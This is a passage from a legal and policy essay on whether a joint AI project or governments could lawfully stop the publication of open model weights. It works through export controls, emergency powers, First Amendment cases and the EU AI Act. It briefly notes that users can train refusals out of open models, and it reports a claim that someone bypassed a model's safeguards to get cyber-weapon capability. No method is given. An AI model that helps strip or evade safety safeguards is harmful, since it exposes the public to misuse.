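There is some evidence of deterrence in the opposite direction. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel argues that free Chinese models discourage American companies from training their own. Meta spent billions on Llama 4, which did no better than smaller and cheaper Chinese models, and in April 2026 it launched its next model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. bturtel runs a start-up that builds on open models, so he benefits from the releases he worries about. Meta later returned to open weights, however, with Muse Spark Open and with Muse-Glimmer-30B, which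 had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face report: Chinese models lead open-source AI worldwide, two to five months behind closed models"). A company with another source of income could afford to wait and try again.

Amazon is a similar case. It could have hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Ergo on Raschka's index, but it published Ergo four weeks after Kimi's weights came out. This may be partly because one score isn't enough to tell which model is best for a particular customer. Amazon (2026) found that Ergo solved 65.4% of a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, while Kimi solved 58.6%. A joint project would have to beat outside developers on many kinds of work to leave them with no customers.

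### Which older models would be safe to publish

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. The paper assumes that skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a rival's release. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which it finds substitutes. The baseline rates are 0.95 per year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after three months 21% of the attackers and 16% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model then would give most skilled attackers a capability they lacked. Casual attackers, who have hardly any other way to get it, would gain almost the full capability. The rates are assumed, not measured, but they illustrate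 how a model can be old by commercial standards and still be new to most of the people who would misuse it.

If the project released its models soon enough to displace outside developers, the releases would be too early to be safe in the fields where outsiders are furthest behind. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about four months overall but by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A three-month-old model from the project would therefore be about a month ahead of other open models overall and three or four months ahead in cyber capabilities. Releasing it would bring the danger forward by only a few weeks if outsiders were about to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, but in cyber they would still be months away from doing so.

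Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it considered what other developers had already published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. A joint project could at first make the same comparison before releasing its older models. But if these releases succeeded in driving out outside developers, there would be no comparable outside models, and each new release by the project would itself add to the danger.

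The project could reduce the risk by giving defenders the model before it published the weights. Commey calls this a defender-first window and points out that it helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. With a window of *τ* years and defenders who finish at a rate *μ*, the chance of that is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

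If defenders need three months on average (*μ* = 4), a three-month window succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month window 74%. To stay ahead of outsiders, the project would need a 1.7-month window, which succeeds only 41% of the time.

The project might instead publish a version that lacks the dangerous abilities. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because users can train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work for some areas of biology, but it is harder for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The project could safely publish models that outsiders had already matched in every dangerous field, but doing so would not drive any of them out.

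### Who would decide on a release

In the main version of MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, releasing weights is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a release, and so could the United States alone, because the other members together hold only 48% of the votes.

Approval would be difficult. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% together, for a total of 67%, barely more than the two-thirds needed. If one founder with an average share voted against a release, the rest would need votes from countries that had bought in later.

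The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix is looser, because it requires only two-thirds of the votes. That might give the United States sole control. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The draft doesn't specify whether shares held by companies count toward the total. MacAskill does suggest encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of them, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If that proved feasible, six governments would have to agree to a release, whatever the vote.

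These rules suit occasional releases better than a regular schedule. To stay ahead of outsiders, the project would have to publish every two or three months, and rivals' investors would watch each vote for signs that the project was about to stop. Members could instead approve a schedule once and let a minority of founders suspend it in an emergency. This would make the threat to outsiders more believable, but models would be released unless enough founders objected in time.

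The draft treaty also commits the project to building "secure" AI, which it defines partly as models that nobody could realistically alter into unsafe ones. Anyone with a model's weights can alter it, so members who took the definition seriously could vote to publish only models that would be harmless even after hostile retraining. That would probably exclude anything close to the frontier.

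## Could the United States lawfully forbid the publication of weights?

If a joint project can't drive outside developers out of business, its members can still try to stop their own companies from publishing weights. The United States matters most among the likely members, because of its computing power and because Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published the weights of strong models there. No federal statute forbids this. To ban it, the government would have to stretch its powers over exports or emergencies, or ask Congress for a new law. Developers could challenge either kind of ban as a violation of their freedom of speech under the First Amendment.

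### Export controls and the exclusion for published technology

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They define exports broadly enough to include, for example, an American company giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

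The main exception to the regulations is published material, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can obtain and pass on freely, including from an open website. An engineer can therefore post a design online without a licence, even though foreigners will read it. Weights that anyone may download and share seem to qualify too.

BIS has narrowed this exception twice. It still controls some published encryption software and some gun-making files posted on the internet, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The gun provision covers files that are ready to load into a machine that makes the weapon. Weights are also ready to load, so BIS could plausibly write a third provision for AI models.

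In January 2025, the United States decided not to forbid the publication of weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, put weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but left out published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the reason given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that the benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" suggests that BIS saw the exemption as a choice it could revisit. On 13 May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

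### The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

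*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

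On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He then withdrew the controls altogether after BIS reassessed the risk, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that both models were available again on 1 July.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that nobody had used these provisions before to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

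Treating online access as an export was also new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the order about a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

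### Could the same power stop publication?

A ban on publishing weights would avoid the weakest point in the June order. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the model to that user. Someone who downloads weights receives the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control.

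The exclusion for published technology is a bigger obstacle. Suppose Commerce had sent Amazon a similar letter the day before Amazon posted Ergo. Ergo's weights weren't public yet, so Commerce could have argued that the regulations still covered them. Amazon could have replied that the exclusion exists so that people can publish unclassified technology without asking permission. Amazon seems to have the better argument under the present rules, but BIS could weaken it by adding weights to the exclusion's existing exceptions for guns and encryption.

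A new exception would still need support in the statute. According to the text on FindLaw, interim controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes a public comment period. That process must also consider how well controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. If Chinese developers already publish equally capable models, officials would find it hard to claim that an American ban achieved much.

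The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old laws. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to the agencies that administer them. Under its major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. A permanent publication ban based on a law that doesn't mention these models would be an obvious target for this kind of challenge.

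The administration now relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, but *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In August the administration reportedly finished a detailed framework and kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. But if an open-weight developer published without taking part, the government would have to show a court some other legal authority for stopping it.

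### Emergency powers

The president's broadest economic powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) describes it as broad authority to regulate economic transactions once the president has declared a national emergency. The act applies to dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It doesn't obviously cover an American company that gives weights to the American public, though the government would argue that foreigners can download them too.

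IEEPA also has an exemption that could be decisive, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials", directly or indirectly. The exemption covers any format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the app carried its users' videos and messages.

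Nobody knows whether weights are informational materials. They store a great deal of information, but people rarely read them directly. Legion Legaltech argued in its suit that Fable and its outputs both qualified. The case for exempting published weights may be stronger than the case for exempting an online service, because the Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, and a hosted model generates its answers on request.

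In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further when six justices held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The justices disagreed about the reasoning, and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the future of the major questions doctrine far from settled. Even so, a president who used IEEPA to ban the publication of weights would be asking the Court to read the law broadly soon after narrowing it, and to ignore an exemption that might well apply.

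Sanctions on foreign developers would be easier to defend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could sanction Chinese open-weight laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE. Sanctions on Moonshot, for example, would stop Americans from paying it or signing contracts with it. They might not stop Americans from downloading its free weights, because the Berman Amendment protects imports as well as exports.

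### What the First Amendment would require

A new act of Congress could solve the problem of statutory authority but not the constitutional one. How strictly a court examines a law depends on what the law restricts.

- If the law doesn't restrict speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it, and it nearly always wins.
- If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.
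- If the law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it, and it usually loses.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Examples include a court order blocking a newspaper article and a rule that authors must get a licence before publishing. If the government requires licences, it needs clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review.

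This is a problem for anyone who wants to control weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a restriction has to take effect before publication. A licensing requirement would do this most reliably, but courts distrust it more than any other form of control. Congress could instead impose heavy penalties after publication. Amazon would probably obey such a law because it has a great deal to lose, but an anonymous group that had finished training a model might not.

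### The cases on computer code

The main precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The court held that source code was protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and allowed no effective court review.

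No court has to follow the 1999 decision in *Bernstein*, because the full court agreed to hear the case again, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a final decision on appeal. EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein, says the encryption litigation helped to establish that "code is speech", and says controls on AI models raise the same concerns.

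Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it conveys ideas about programming. It also said that courts should consider what the code does and apply intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court because the government had since changed the export rules.

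*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the best guide to how a court might treat weights. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that code is speech even in the form that machines run, and that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what DeCSS did rather than what it expressed.

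If judges followed *Corley*, they could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them. The government would argue that it was restricting a machine's ability to break into networks, not any ideas the weights express.

### The bomb article and the gun files

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens work it out for themselves.

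Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he would allow such an order only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the bomb article met this standard and temporarily barred its publication. He could also rely on a specific statute, which the government had lacked in 1971. Before an appeals court could rule, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

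The case shows that a judge will sometimes restrain publication when the danger is extreme and Congress has passed a law to address it. Its ending also shows a weakness in any ban on publishing weights. If Moonshot published an equally dangerous model while an American court was blocking the release of another, the government would have little reason to continue its case.

*Defense Distributed* is a closer analogy to weights, because people could use the files in that case to make something. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted designs for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department told the company to take them down and apply for permission under the arms export rules. The company sued in 2015. According to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the trial court treated the files as speech but refused to suspend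 the rules. It found that the rules targeted the files' effects on national security, not their content, and that they survived intermediate scrutiny.

The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016 by two votes to one, without deciding the First Amendment question. The court reasoned that the company would have lost only time if it eventually won, but that nobody could undo the harm if it published and then lost. The same reasoning applies very well to weights. If a developer had to wait a year or more for a final judgment, rivals would overtake its model in the meantime, so the preliminary ruling might settle the matter in practice.

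### Are weights speech?

These precedents don't settle how courts should treat weights, which people don't write and rarely read. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers share them to communicate results, as mathematicians share formulas. They study the numbers to learn how a model stores facts or why it fails, which they couldn't do from a description. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models are models of "pure speech", because developers make them from human expression and use them to produce more of it, and that strict scrutiny should therefore apply.

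In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues instead for protecting a model's outputs. He writes that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised a similar right of editorial control for social media companies that decide which posts to show. If outputs have this protection, a ban on the weights that produce them would at least burden speech.

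Rozenshtein takes the opposite view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. The law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not anyone's speech, because a developer doesn't know what its model will output and may disagree with it. He therefore finds no speaker for the First Amendment to protect, though he accepts that it gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also concludes that outputs are not communication between people, but allows that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

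Barthold's argument from the right to receive information seems the strongest one for protection, since it doesn't require a human speaker behind each answer. It is weaker when someone wants the weights for their ability to act. A model that answers questions about viruses gives its user information, but the government could more easily regulate one that breaks into a company's network by itself, because that is an action. Most people also download weights to run them, not to study them. Courts would therefore most likely follow *Corley*, giving weights some protection as expression and applying intermediate scrutiny to laws aimed at what the weights do.

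### What courts decided in 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions mostly make that middle course more likely. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to Congress's concern that China could collect Americans' data. In June it applied the same test and upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their users' ages. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) interprets the two decisions as a sign that content-neutral rules with side effects on speech will usually survive.

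A ban on publishing weights would be more severe than either law. TikTok's users could have kept the same app under a different owner, and adults in Texas could still visit the websites after proving their age. If Congress banned a model's publication, nobody could lawfully offer the same weights in another way.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's answers were speech, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old user. She wasn't prepared to hold that they were at that early stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that almost every justice in the *NetChoice* cases doubted whether using AI tools to select posts was protected speech.

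A letter forbidding a single company to publish could also be challenged as a punishment. In 2026 a court blocked the government from enforcing its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". EFF, which filed a brief on Anthropic's side, argues that the label punished the company for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. A general statute with published standards would be much less open to this objection.

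### Three laws that Congress might pass

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to restrict releases. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, which could have made it illegal to post weights where Chinese users could get them. That September he and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Publishing weights would presumably count as deployment.

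A court's ruling on such laws would depend heavily on how it classified weights. No court has ruled on any of these laws, so the outcomes in the table are estimates based on the cases above.

| Law | If weights are not speech | If courts treat weights like DeCSS | If weights are pure speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing all frontier weights | Survives | Doubtful | Almost certainly fails |
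| Ban on publishing models that tests show to be dangerous | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| Limit on training for everyone, whether or not they publish | Survives | Very likely survives | Probably survives |

A ban on publishing all frontier weights would be simple to write but would restrict too much, because it would cover a model that was excellent at office work but no better at hacking than models people can already download. It could also restrict too little. If Congress defined the frontier by computing power, using the 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the ban would miss efficiently trained models such as Kimi K2.5, as would the higher threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty. A judge would ask why the government was suppressing harmless models while leaving dangerous ones alone.

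Congress could answer most of that objection by forbidding publication only of models that pass specified tests. A model might pass, for instance, if it completed a simulated attack on a company network more reliably than any model already available. The government would then have evidence about each model it stopped. But once a foreign developer had published an equally dangerous model, the ban would no longer cover the American one.

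The threshold creates a legal problem, though, because a law that bans a model for being able to explain how to make a pathogen looks like a restriction based on content, which invites strict scrutiny. Such a law might still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful activities. The Court applied a demanding test but deferred to Congress and the executive on national security. Congress would still face less legal risk if it tested what a model can do by itself, such as break into a network, rather than what it can tell people.

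The procedure would matter as much as the threshold. Vagle recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, even though the weights' status under the amendment is unclear. The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that the government should publish its tests, decide within a fixed number of weeks, bear the burden of proving the danger, and go quickly to court if the developer objects. Existing export law would be a poor basis for such a system because it exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the secret framework of August 2026 would be worse.

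A limit on training would be the safest of the three under the First Amendment. It would regulate the use of chips and electricity, much as a safety rule regulates a chemical plant, so courts would not have to decide whether the resulting weights were speech. Developers could object that governments may not stop speech by restricting the means of producing it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, largely because the tax singled out the press. A limit that applied equally to closed developers would therefore be easier to defend than one aimed only at those who planned to publish their weights.

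MacAskill's joint project would need a law of this kind anyway, but it would restrict companies far more than a ban on publication would. It would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training new frontier models of their own, and they might demand compensation. It also wouldn't cover weights that companies had already trained. If Congress wanted to stop dangerous releases and leave the industry otherwise free, a law based on the tested threshold would be the most likely to survive in court.

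### What a treaty would add

A treaty would strengthen the government's case in some ways. Export control law already lists carrying out international agreements among its purposes (GovInfo). The Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress may pass laws to implement a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power, though its authority over interstate commerce would probably be enough here. A treaty would help most if it led other countries to stop similar releases, because the government could then show that an American ban kept dangerous models out of circulation.

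A treaty couldn't override the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free the government from constitutional limits, and the Court has since treated this as settled. It applied the principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down the city of Washington's ban on signs criticising a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy. The city had defended the ban by citing America's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity.

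A treaty to limit publication would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would then usually have to pass a separate law before a court could enforce the treaty against a private company. That law would face the same scrutiny as one passed without a treaty. A treaty that left out China would also provide little evidence that the ban worked.

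## Could European and other likely members lawfully forbid it?

European law gives governments more room to restrict publication than the First Amendment does, because European judges weigh free expression against public safety case by case. The European Union has also gone further than other likely members in regulating AI models. Its AI Act doesn't ban open releases, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to ask a developer to take a model off the market.

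### How the AI Act treats open models

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, exempts developers of open models from the two documentation duties, but only if they let anyone use, alter and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, rule out nearly all restrictions on use. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify because it sets special terms for large hosting companies.

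Developers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". They must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, whether or not they publish the weights. Under Article 51, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models by decision.

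By Epoch AI's estimates, the presumption does not cover Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or gpt-oss-120b. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, a standard that is expected to rise as the frontier moves, according to the guidelines. That standard suits open-weight models poorly, because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The Commission could designate such a model, but the extra duties would begin only when the Commission informed the developer, which might be after the weights were published.

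These rules apply now, despite delays to other parts of the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave businesses more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August. The Commission can demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

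The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office's capacity is small, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit in July.

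### What a recall could achieve

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models. Under Article 3, withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows.

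The developer of a closed model could comply with a recall by switching the model off, while the developer of an open one could delete its official download page, stop running the model for customers and ask hosting companies to do the same. Banks and large hosts would probably obey, so a recall could end most commercial use in Europe, but it would not affect private copies, including those held by criminals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act therefore concentrates on safeguards before release.

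### Could the Commission stop a release in advance?

Developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish a model, but Article 52 requires them to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate how much computing a model will use before the main training run, so the Commission could have several months to prepare.

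*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also gives the European Commission a new emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission can demand access to the weights for testing as well. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

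The emergency power requires evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. That evidence would be easy to find if the developer had failed to notify the Commission. If the developer had notified it and run the required tests, the Commission would have to argue that publishing the weights itself breached the duty to reduce systemic risk, because users can then strip out the safeguards. That argument seems good when the model can do serious harm.

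The developer would have good arguments too. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that concern model evaluations and the procedure for fines, while Article 93 provides only for requests. A court might decide that the Commission had given itself a power that the Parliament and the member states never granted. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines treat a model as regulated from the start of its main training run, but they can't override the Act.

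The Act applies to foreign developers when they supply a model in the Union, even free of charge, and under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as supply. But Moonshot could exclude the European market in its licence and publish elsewhere, and Europeans could still obtain copies. The Act also covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so an anonymous group that published weights as a hobby might not be covered.

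### The rights that a publication ban would affect

The EU could avoid these disputes by passing an explicit ban, but the ban would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression (Article 11), scientific research (Article 13) and the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects expression "regardless of frontiers". Governments may limit all of these rights. The business right is the weakest, because the EU's Court of Justice allows broad economic regulation.

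Weights would probably count as expression in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1990 that Article 10 protects the means of communicating as well as the content. In 2013 it accepted that the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, had exercised their freedom of expression, but it let their Swedish convictions for copyright offences stand. The main legal question would therefore be whether a ban on weights was justified.

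Under Article 52 of the Charter, a ban must have a basis in law, leave the essence of each right intact and serve a genuine public interest. It must also be proportionate: it must help to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary and not do more harm than good. The Convention requires a similar assessment.

Bans like the two discussed for the United States would aim at public security. The narrow one would cover a model only while it is better at breaking into networks than anything people can already download. The broad one would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A legislature could draft both clearly enough, although the narrow ban would need published tests.

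The narrow ban would help achieve its aim. If outsiders were six months from matching the model, defenders would have six months to repair the flaws it can find. The broad ban would work inconsistently. It would stop OpenAI from publishing its 2023 model GPT-4 but allow the release of the much stronger Kimi K2.5. This would be a serious defect, because the Court of Justice expects a restriction to pursue its aim consistently.

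To argue that the narrow ban is unnecessary, a developer could propose removable safeguards or a warning to users, but neither would work as well as withholding a dangerous model. A fixed delay while defenders prepared might be a stronger proposal, and a careful legislature would write that into the ban. The broad ban has an obvious milder alternative, which is to test each model and stop only the dangerous ones. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law on storing phone and internet records, partly because it covered everybody without distinction.

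The narrow ban would do limited harm, since researchers could still publish their methods and the company could still sell access. The broad ban would stop universities from studying the weights of many harmless models and would threaten companies such as Mistral that rely on publishing them. A court would probably uphold the narrow ban and reject the broad one, unless the government could show that nearly every model above the threshold was dangerous.

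Even the narrow ban would depend on what other countries did. In the 1980s English courts stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified at first, but not after the book had come out in the United States. By the same reasoning, a court should lift a ban on a European model once Moonshot has published an equally capable one, and the narrow ban would end automatically at that point.

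### What the Union decides and what its states decide

The Union can regulate products across its single market, and the Court of Justice has accepted that this power can include banning a product. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling oral tobacco in every member state except Sweden. A publication ban would need a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so one state alone could not block it.

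Individual states have less freedom to act through ordinary safety law. The AI Act sets common rules so that AI products can move freely between states, and it bars national restrictions that it doesn't authorise. But national security remains each state's responsibility under the EU treaties. France could therefore try to stop a particular release on security grounds, and Mistral could challenge in court whether security was the real reason. A German ban would also have to comply with the country's constitution, which forbids censorship before publication.

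### Export controls and material in the public domain

The other legal route is export control. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain a common list of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which each state applies through its own laws. The list's controls on software and technology exclude anything "in the public domain", meaning material available without restrictions on further sharing, apart from copyright. EU and British export rules contain the same exclusion. Open weights under a permissive licence seem to meet this definition once they are online.

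It is less clear whether the exclusion covers publishing something for the first time. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so the case left no lasting precedent.

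To control publication reliably, members would have to add model weights to the Wassenaar control list and stop the public-domain exclusion from applying to them. A formal change is unlikely because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Members could still act without one. EU law allows a state to control unlisted dual-use items for public security, and the Netherlands used this power to restrict exports of chip-making machines in 2023. The Commission can also update the EU's common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted by treaty, so the treaty founding a joint project might provide a basis for adding weights.

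Australia, one of the founders in MacAskill's plan, restricts publication more directly. Its defence trade law requires approval before anyone publishes technology on its military list, and lets the defence minister prohibit the publication of listed dual-use technology.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada

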